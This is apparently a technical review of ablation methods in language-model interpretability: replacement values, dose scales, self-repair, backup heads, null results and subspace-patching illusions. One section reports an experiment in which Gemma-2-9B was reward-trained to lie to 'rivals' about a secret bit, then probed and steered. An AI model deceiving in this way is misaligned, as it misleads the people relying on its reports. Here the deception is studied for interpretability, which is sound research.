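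Unfamiliar activations can switch on parts of a network that normal inputs leave idle. Grant and colleagues built a circuit with four inputs and three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. One unit computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4),$$

which is zero for every natural input. They took the class B input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and added the difference between the class averages. The answer changed to A, but only because the idle unit had turned on. With the other class B input, the same edit worked through a unit that class A normally uses, so the behaviour alone could not reveal the problem.

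Zero ablation can activate the same unit. The third input is 1 in every natural example, so it carries no information about the class, and replacing it with its mean changes nothing. But setting it to zero raises the total for the class A input $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ from 0.25 to 1.25, so an experimenter would find that it strongly affects the score.

Grant and colleagues also found that three common interventions on real models moved activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this shift harmless for many claims if it does not affect the later layers, and they recommend reporting its size and repeating the test in different contexts.

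*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how much its interventions changed activations in Gemma 3. The resulting activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. This is only weak evidence that the interventions kept activations realistic, because natural activations at this position are already almost parallel. Patching one token position restored 24.3 per cent of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position, a control, restored none, although both interventions shifted the activation by a similar amount. This comparison is better evidence because it makes general disruption a less likely explanation, unless later layers don't read the control position.

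### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation to reduce spoofing. They search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's output closest to the original, starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. If $g(c)$ is the average loss with the component fixed at $c$, zero ablation gives a loss of $g(0)$ and resampling gives the average of $g(c)$ over random values, and neither can be lower than the minimum of $g$.

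Li and Janson (2024) compared four ablation methods on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. One was optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises the model's average loss. For the median component, it did 11.1 per cent as much damage to the model's performance as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the component's information about the prompt, so most of the damage from the other three, for the median component, came from the values they inserted.

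Counterfactual ablation is different because the inserted value comes from a matched prompt that shares most of its words with the original, so the value still carries information about the original prompt. Li and Janson considered it the best of the older methods when good matched prompts exist. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

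An optimal constant can still carry false information. If a model marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked, as Solinsky and Pakhomov inferred for Pythia-70m, there may be no value that means "number unknown". The constant also depends on the prompts, so if 90 per cent of them are plural, the least harmful value will probably indicate a plural.

Optimal ablation had mixed results in later work. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different replacement values. On the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual values had an error score of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. But the benchmark also used counterfactual values to score the circuits, which favours circuits found the same way. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, counterfactual values did worst,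 scoring 0.73 against 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.78 for means, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These gaps are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that much of the counterfactual method's lead on the name task depended on the scoring.

Mueller and colleagues also report that optimal ablation takes too long to run in large models. The running time matters less for a single candidate direction, because the constant is one number and a researcher can try a few dozen values.

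The choice of replacement matters most when an experiment ablates nearly everything. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin kept only the components that a search had identified as important for a prediction and replaced all the others. The model still made the same prediction in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeros did best for a reason unrelated to the components that were kept. Most of what a model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts, and zero ablation removes that effect.

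*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports equally large differences between models. Its circuits for a code-documentation task were selected using counterfactual replacement values. When tested with mean ablation, they had an accuracy of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B but 0.00 in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Putting every replacement on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these methods differ mainly in how far they move a component, and that the data, rather than the researcher, usually determines the distance. Their scale requires pairs of prompts that differ in one property. Let $a(x)$ be the component's value on the prompt the model is reading and $a(x')$ its value on the partner. With

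$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x),$$

replacing the component with $v$ (here a number, not a direction) applies the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. Doses below −1 push it past that value.

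Suppose the component's value is 4 on a plural prompt and 2 on its singular partner, so the midpoint is 3. If the model runs on the plural prompt, $\Delta = -2$. Zero ablation then gives $\lambda = 2(3 - 0)/(-2) = -3$, and replacing the value with a dataset mean of 2.5 gives $\lambda = 2(3 - 2.5)/(-2) = -0.5$. If the model runs on the singular prompt, $\Delta = 2$ and both values of $\lambda$ change sign.

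| Replacement | Value | Dose on the plural prompt | Dose on the singular prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Counterfactual | the partner's | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +3 |

Zero ablation was meant to remove the number signal, but it triples the signal's size on both prompts and also reverses it on the plural prompt. Mean ablation only weakens the signal on the singular prompt and slightly reverses it on the plural prompt. Two researchers could therefore run these standard ablations on the same component and correctly report very different results.

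The average dose of mean ablation depends on the reference set. If a fraction $q$ of the reference prompts belong to the same class as the current one, the dose averages $2q - 1$ over pairs. A balanced set gives an average of zero, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from zero because the formula divides by the difference between the two prompts. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it reached 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability.

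### Neurons that already opposed the answer

Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to study how four models judge whether statements are true. They made a false version of each known fact by changing one detail, then kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that contribute most to the right answer. The table shows the results of replacing the core's value on one statement with its value on the other statement in the pair. The lead is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, in logits, summed over both statements in a pair.

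| Model | Core neurons | Lead in the intact model | Lead at a dose of −1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues say the core carries more than half of the effect, but a dose of −1 reverses its signal instead of removing it. If *every* activation took its partner's value, the model would give the partner's answer and the lead would fall by 200 per cent. The core therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the possible change, which is still a lot for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

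They then measured how 81 later directions, many of them single neurons, respond as the core's dose changes. A direction's contribution $E_r$ is how much the right answer's lead on a single statement (not summed over the pair, as in the table) falls when that direction also takes its partner's value. Within the normal range, from +1 to −1, they model it as a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = b_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

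For one neuron in Mistral's layer 31, $b_r$ is −0.393 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.398. In the intact model, the neuron lowers the right answer's lead on each statement by about 0.79. With the core at the midpoint, it lowers the lead by 0.39, and with the core fully swapped, it has almost no effect. At larger doses, it raises the lead.

This neuron was already opposing the core's signal before any ablation. Its contribution rose by 0.8 because the swap weakened the signal and therefore the opposition, so no new mechanism had to start. Someone who compared only the intact and swapped models might call this rise self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues propose weakened opposition as a general explanation of self-repair.

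Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 work against the core's signal and 16 pass it on. The slopes show that these directions respond to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +0.5 and −0.5, where the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Quadratic curves predicted those points better, with about a sixth of the squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear within the normal range and levels off beyond −1, but its exact shape remains open.

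Other results support the claim that the coupling exists before ablation. The alignment between the core's output weights and a later direction's input weights predicts the coupling's strength, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It predicts the direction's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence about the slope. The same later directions respond in versions of the models without instruction training. Ahmad and colleagues found that the final rescaling of activations, another proposed cause of self-repair, explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the directions they checked.

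They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the roughly linear pattern, and all seven opposed the core's signal. Earlier researchers had labelled five of these seven as backups because they seemed to take over after an ablation.

This is good evidence that standing opposition explains much of the apparent compensation in these two tasks. It doesn't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and switches on only after an ablation. The main study covers only one task and one answer position, and it selected later directions for their links to words such as "true" and "fake". The ratio of 52 to 16 may therefore not hold elsewhere.

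### When zero and mean ablation pick different heads

In a 2026 blog post, the choice of replacement value changed the conclusion. The post trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found an entry that activates when a word repeats, as at the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." To find which attention head drives the entry, the post ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 prompts that each contained a repeated token.

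| Head | Change in the entry, zero ablation | Change in the entry, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appears to drive the entry. Under mean ablation, head 3 has little effect, and the largest change comes from head 2, in the opposite direction. An account of a one-head circuit had already been drafted before mean ablation was tried. One proposed explanation for the disagreement is that the model had never processed a head output of exactly zero.

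Mean ablation may have missed a real effect, because the reference set consisted of the same prompts, all with repeated tokens. If head 3 writes a similar "this is a repeat" signal on all of them, that signal is part of its average, and mean ablation leaves it in place. On the dose scale, $q$ is then 1 and the average dose is +1, which is no ablation. Taking the mean over prompts without repeats would be a better test. Ablating head 6 reduced another entry by about 30 per cent under both methods.

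Retraining the SAE with two more random seeds changed the numbering of the entries, but with each seed the top five included one for repeated tokens. Ablating the 50 entries most associated with copying lowered accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points across the three seeds. These results support the claim that such entries recur and matter for copying. They are much weaker support for any claim about head 3, because the per-seed figures are for ablating the entries together, not for comparing heads.

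### Matching the replacement to the claim

Mean ablation with a balanced reference set is a reasonable default for showing that a model uses information that varies along a direction. Optimal ablation is better for estimating how much worse the model performs without that information. Zero ablation is suited to testing whether the model depends on the direction at all, including any constant signal along it. It is a poor test of a feature whose average is far from zero, and a random control direction won't reveal the problem because its average is usually much closer to zero.

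Counterfactual replacement gives the most specific prediction when the claim is that a direction carries a particular property. If a direction carries grammatical number, then giving "The keys to the cabinet" the value from "The key to the cabinet" should change "are" to "is" and leave the tense alone. Resampling can show that some variation along the direction matters, but its average effect combines prompts that barely changed with prompts that received the opposite signal, so researchers should also report the spread. With any of these methods, the choice of value doesn't matter if the edit is made at the wrong point in the layer, as in the case Huang found.

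A single replacement value shows the effect of an edit at only one dose. Suppose that editing either of two directions lowers the right verb's lead from 3 logits to 0 at a dose of −1. The lead falls steadily for one direction, reaching 1.5 at the midpoint, but for the other it stays at 3 until a dose of −0.8 and then collapses. Counterfactual ablation would give the same result for both. One would expect the steady decline if later layers use the component as a graded signal. The collapse could mean that they apply a threshold, or that the edited activation is unusual enough to disrupt them.

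Removing a growing fraction of the component is not the same as controlling the dose. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) uses the formula

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the plural value of 4 becomes 3, a dose of 0, while the singular value of 2 becomes 1.5, a dose of +1.5. The same setting removes the signal from one prompt and strengthens it in the other. That study also passes the edited activation straight to the output step, so its curve leaves out any effect through later layers.

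A dose curve needs matched prompts and a few extra runs at different replacement values, such as +0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 and −3. Running the control directions and off-target tasks at the same values shows whether the effect is selective where activations are still normal. If the target behaviour changes only at −3, a value that neither prompt in the pair produces, the ablation gives little evidence about how the model uses normal values.

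## If ablation changes nothing, is there no feature?

Suppose a researcher projects out a candidate direction for grammatical number after "The keys to the cabinet", and the model still prefers "are" as strongly as before. The model may not use the direction, but a null result like this has at least six other explanations, each predicting a different outcome in a follow-up test.

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Outcome that supports it |
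|---|---|---|
| The model does not use the property at this point | Replace the whole activation with one from a singular prompt, and remove any copies elsewhere | The verb stays the same |
| The ablation left some of the property behind | Train a new probe on the ablated activations | It beats probes trained on shuffled labels |
| Copies exist elsewhere | Ablate the copies together | The joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages |
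| Later components compensate | Hold the suspected components at their intact outputs and ablate again | Damage appears |
| Several directions or a curve carry the property | Remove a larger subspace, and check it with a nonlinear probe | Damage appears only with the larger subspace |
| The change was too small | Move the component further, for example to its singular value | The verb changes at the larger dose |
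| The test lacked power | Compute a confidence interval | It includes effects large enough to matter |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A new probe, like those Jiang trained, is a sensible first test.

### A bit that survives its ablation

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A linear probe read the bit perfectly from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Projecting out the probe's direction at layer 32 of 42 left the model's answers unchanged, but a new probe recovered the bit perfectly from the ablated activations.

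Jayabahu then removed up to eight directions with iterative nullspace projection. The table shows how well a new probe could read the bit afterwards (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Directions removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.913 | 0.997 |
| Layer 32 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.608 |

Throughout, the model told allies the truth in at least 99.8 per cent of trials. To find out what a probe would score with no information, Jayabahu shuffled the labels 20 times and trained a probe on each version. At layer 32, the 95th percentile of these scores was about 0.58, which is above 0.5 partly because the score counts a reliably wrong probe as informative. Every ablation at both layers left the bit more readable than that. Removing two or four directions at layer 32 met a looser limit of 0.600, but removing eight did not, so removing more directions did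 not steadily come closer to removing the bit completely.

Jayabahu therefore draws no causal conclusion from the unchanged behaviour, which would be evidence about whether the model uses the bit only if the ablation had removed it. At layer 24, the surviving information is enough to explain the null result. At layer 32 it probably isn't, since a trace that weak could hardly support nearly perfect answers. Attention heads in the last ten layers may have read the bit from the prompt again, or the activation may have carried it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

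The amount of data used to fit the directions also affects how much an ablation removes. When Jayabahu used fewer examples than the activation has dimensions (3,584), removing two directions at layer 32 left the bit readable at 0.727. With 4,000 examples, this fell to 0.600.

### Shared and curved directions

A property can also survive ablation because the model represents it in more than one direction. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found two SAE entries in Gemma-3-4B that both help move the model between speaking as a character and speaking as a detached assistant. Steering against both at once had the strongest effect. The experiment used steering rather than ablation, but it suggests that testing either entry alone would underestimate the mode they share.

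When a feature's values lie along a curve, completely removing one direction can still leave every value distinct. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at angle zero. Projecting out the horizontal axis leaves each day's sine, which is different for all seven days. A nonlinear probe or a later feed-forward network could still tell the days apart. The right test here would be to remove the whole plane containing the circle.

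### Two copies

Suppose a model stores the plural signal twice, with strengths $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and a later layer gives the right verb a lead of

$$3 \times \min(1,\; a + b)$$

logits. One copy is enough to produce the full lead, so removing either does nothing.

| Removed | $a + b$ | Lead of the right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| First copy | 1 | 3 |
| Second copy | 1 | 3 |
| Both copies | 0 | 0 |

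The separate damages add up to zero, but the joint damage is 3 logits. Ablating each direction separately would suggest that neither matters, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. A single ablation has no effect only if the later layer can produce the full lead from the remaining copy. If the lead were instead $1.5\,(a + b)$, there would still be two copies, but removing either would reduce the lead by 1.5 logits.

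Testing all pairs would be slow, and with three copies it would still miss the effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead start from a set $S$ of components that a researcher already suspects. For every other component $u$, they compare the effect of ablating it with $S$ removed to its effect in the intact model:

$$\text{growth}(u) = D(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - D(u).$$

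In the example, the second copy's growth is 3 when $S$ is the first copy, while a direction the model never uses has a growth of zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can receive the same value from any score computed separately for each component in the intact model, so some joint intervention is necessary to distinguish them.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help write the correct name to the output. Ablating all three changed the correct name's lead, initially 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Ranking heads by growth separated the backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.603 for ranking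 by single ablations. As a control, they replaced the original three heads with other sets of three that did similar damage at a similar depth. The score fell to 0.40 on average, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

### The Hydra effect

A backup that becomes active after an ablation is one form of self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* by giving Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond.

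For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. After the loss of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the top token lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response of later layers.

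Earlier researchers suspected dropout as a cause, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so might reward redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so it can't be a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and in single attention heads. In Pythia-1B they ablated each head on a million tokens and defined self-repair as

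$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers found repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

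Some of the repair comes from rescaling and needs no backup. Before producing its output, a model divides the final activation by a measure of its length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the activation, so dividing by the smaller length enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and the rescaling enlarges the remainder by 2 per cent. The new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head mattered most, rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of the head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or keeping the rescaling fixed.

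They also traced some of the repair to a small number of neurons that normally oppose the head's output and oppose it less once the head is ablated. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined.

### Backup or released opposition?

McGrath and colleagues had already described two circuits that hide an ablation in different ways. Let a component output $x = u$, and let a later one respond with $f$, so that the final output is $y = x + f$. In self-repair, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing. In erasure, $f$ is always $-x$. With $u = 2$, setting $x$ to zero gives the following:

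| Circuit | Intact output | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Neither ablation changes the output, but the component supplies the intact model's output only in the first circuit. Holding $f$ at its intact value during the ablation makes the output fall by 2 in both cases, so this test detects an offset without showing which kind it is. The two kinds differ in the value of $f$ before the ablation, which is 0 in one circuit and −2 in the other.

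Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair as weakened opposition, as in the second circuit. They test this by weakening the signal by different amounts. A component that switches on should stay at its resting value until the signal is weak enough, whereas one that was already opposing the signal should change steadily from the start.

Other results suggest that both mechanisms exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve earlier text. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. The backup heads hardly responded when the experiment removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them, so they must also react to changes that reach them through other components.

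The growth score also bears on this dispute, because if a component only stops opposing a signal, ablating it should matter less afterwards and its growth should be negative. The documented backups in GPT-2 small mostly ranked high on growth, which suggests that they really do take over. However, Gong and colleagues removed heads by setting them to zero. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, that can reverse a signal instead of removing it, and a component that opposes the reversed signal would then support the right answer. Repeating the growth test with the signal set to its midpoint would help settle the dispute.

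Almost all of this evidence concerns whole heads and layers. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect also occurs for features, so a researcher who suspects that later layers compensate for an ablated direction has to test for it.

### Plateaus in activation space

A model may also ignore a small change to an activation without any component taking over. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the activation after the first layer gradually from its value on one prompt, $A$, to its value on another, $B$:

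$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha\,(B - A), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

At each step, Janiak and colleagues measured how far the final activation had moved. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", it barely moved at first, then jumped and levelled off. Between prompts with similar meanings, it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with model size and with training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

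These flat regions, or plateaus, may help a model suppress interference between features in superposition while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a model responds more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of two, as it should if it corrects errors in this way.

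They rotated early-layer activations towards a direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They did this for two directions separately, giving angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and then for mixtures of the two. If $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture, and $\alpha$ is the angle it needs, the results fit

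$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p = 2$, moving an activation a given distance has the same effect along a pure direction as along a mixture. If $p > 2$, the activation has to move further along a mixture to produce the same effect. The exponent was about 2.3 for difference-of-means directions in six models, and above 2 for SAE directions in Gemma-2-9B. It was about 2 for random directions and principal components.

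This is good evidence that models respond differently to some candidate directions than to arbitrary ones, though the difference is small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives $\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}\sin\alpha_1$, so at $p = 2.3$, $\sin\alpha$ is only about 5 per cent larger than $\sin\alpha_1$. Plateaus might also have another cause, such as a general robustness to unusual activations. A high exponent alone does not identify a feature, because a search for high exponents also finds directions that don't otherwise behave like features.

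For ablation, the size of the plateau matters more than the exponent. Projecting out a direction that holds a fraction $s$ of an activation's squared length rotates the activation by an angle $\theta$ with $\sin\theta = \sqrt{s}$. If $s$ is 1 per cent, the rotation is 5.7 degrees, and for a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.9 degrees. If the output only starts to change at a larger angle, the ablation may change nothing even though later layers use the direction. Rotating the activation further along the same direction would reveal this. The comparison is approximate, because the plateau experiments mostly push activations towards features, while ablation removes one.

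Jayabahu's steering experiments show how to check whether a dose is large enough. Adding the probe's direction at up to 8.6 per cent of the typical activation length had no effect on the reward-trained model's lies to rivals. Jayabahu then raised the dose to 135 per cent, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A different direction, fitted only on prompts from allies, did change answers at comparable doses, so the doses were large enough to steer this model.

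### Effects the test could have missed

A null result also depends on how small an effect the experiment could detect. Accuracy can stay the same when the model loses confidence, as it did for the name features, so the measure should be log probability where possible. Compensation makes detection harder. Suppose ablating a direction would lower the log probability by 0.4 nats, but later layers restore 70 per cent of that, leaving a loss of 0.12 nats. If losses vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.07, and a test at the 5 per cent level would miss the effect more often than not.

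At the smaller doses, none of the 1,000 answers in each of Jayabahu's conditions became truthful, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of truthful answers in each condition was no higher than 0.3 per cent. But the model had given no truthful answers to rivals before steering either, so the experiment could have detected a direction that made the model lie less, but not one that made it lie more.

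### When a null counts against a feature

How much a null result counts depends on the claim. A null result most easily refutes the claim that the behaviour requires the direction. If the researcher removes the direction at every layer and position, and a sufficiently precise test shows no loss, the behaviour doesn't require it. This holds even if other directions carry copies of the same information, since the copies would explain why the direction isn't required.

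Showing that the model does not normally *use* the direction takes more evidence. Copies of the direction's information, or components that compensate for its loss, could hide its contribution, so ablating it should still change nothing when the researcher also removes the suspected copies and holds the suspected compensating components fixed. Replacing the activation's value along the direction with its value from a matched prompt should change nothing either. The same procedure should detect a direction known to matter in the same model; otherwise, the null result may only mean that the procedure doesn't work.

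An ablation can show that the model doesn't use the *property* at all only if it meets Harding's requirement of removing every readable form of that property. Ablating one direction almost never does this. If ablating a direction for grammatical number changed nothing in any of the tests for use, that would be strong evidence that the direction isn't the feature behind "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are". The model could still represent number elsewhere, and could still use this direction to choose between "this" and "these".

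## Can an ablation mislead about what the model normally uses?

Ablating a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the intact model doesn't use that direction. This can happen when the ablated direction mixes two directions with different properties. Suppose the activation's component along a unit vector $d$ varies with grammatical number, but no later part of the model uses $d$. Later layers do respond to a second unit vector $m$, orthogonal to $d$, but the activation normally has no component along $m$. In the plane of $d$ and $m$, the activation is therefore $a\,d$, where $a$ is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.

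Let the candidate be $v = (d + m)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation's component along $v$ is $a/\sqrt{2}$, so projecting it out leaves

$$a\,d - \frac{a}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{d + m}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{a}{2}\,d - \frac{a}{2}\,m.$$

The ablation has removed half of a signal that nothing in the model uses and added a new one along $m$, which later layers do use. The new signal is negative for plural subjects and positive for singular ones. If a positive value along $m$ favours plural verbs, the ablation pushes the model towards the wrong verb in both cases.

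Several of the usual checks would miss this. A random direction of equal magnitude has almost no component along $m$, so the candidate easily beats that control. The effect depends on $a$, so it looks specific to number, and it repeats on new prompts because $d$ and $m$ stay the same. Ablating the two parts separately does expose it:

| Removed | What remains in the plane | New signal along $m$ |
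|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $0$ | none |
| $m$ | $a\,d$ | none |
| $v$ | $\frac{a}{2}d - \frac{a}{2}m$ | $-\frac{a}{2}$ |
| the whole plane | $0$ | none |

Removing the whole plane has a smaller effect than removing one direction in it, which would be very odd if $v$ carried a signal that the model uses.

The components of $v$ along $d$ and $m$ needn't be equal. If $v$ makes an angle $\theta$ with $d$, the ablation writes $-a \sin\theta \cos\theta$ along $m$. The magnitude is largest at 45 degrees, but a candidate with a cosine of 0.98 to $d$ still writes about a fifth of $a$. A difference of means should contain almost nothing along $m$, because the activations don't vary there. The risk is greater for a direction trained to change the output, because training rewards any component that helps change it.

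### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this problem for subspace patching, which replaces the component along $v$ with its value from another prompt. They call $d$ causally disconnected and $m$ dormant. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant.

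Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input $x'$ turns the hidden values into

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

so the output is $x'$, exactly as if one had replaced the third unit. Ablation misleads in the same way. Projecting the direction out leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ and an output of zero, which is also the result of projecting out the third unit. The output is gone, although the unit that carries the signal still has its full value.

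Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the name task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to copy the other name. Earlier researchers had found that the feed-forward network in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has a chosen effect. They trained one direction in the feed-forward network's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it.

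The feed-forward network multiplies its 3,072 hidden values by a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if the main name-copying heads read it. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each patch removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the other name leads on average.

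| Patched | Fall in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Its trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Its trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the entire activation slightly *increases* the model's preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction has almost as much effect without its disconnected part. The test sentences used new names, places and templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the feed-forward result. Makelov and colleagues also found a stronger direction after giving the feed-forward network random weights. The direction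 therefore seems to exist because of the network's position in the model, regardless of what the network has learned.

They also tested an edit close to an ablation. In GPT-2 XL, they fitted vectors $v$ so that replacing the feed-forward activation $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ would imitate a known method of changing a stored fact. Because $v$ could have any length, this edit isn't strictly a projection. In layers 20 to 35, the edit closely matched the original method. When they removed the disconnected part of $v$, the edit produced less than a thousandth of the possible rise in the false answer's probability.

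### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist, but they reject the term "illusion". They think the effect reflects how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find it.

Their main technical argument is that the correct direction also fails the test for the illusion. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is the third unit's, $(0, 0, 1)$. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector keeps only 20 per cent of the effect. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

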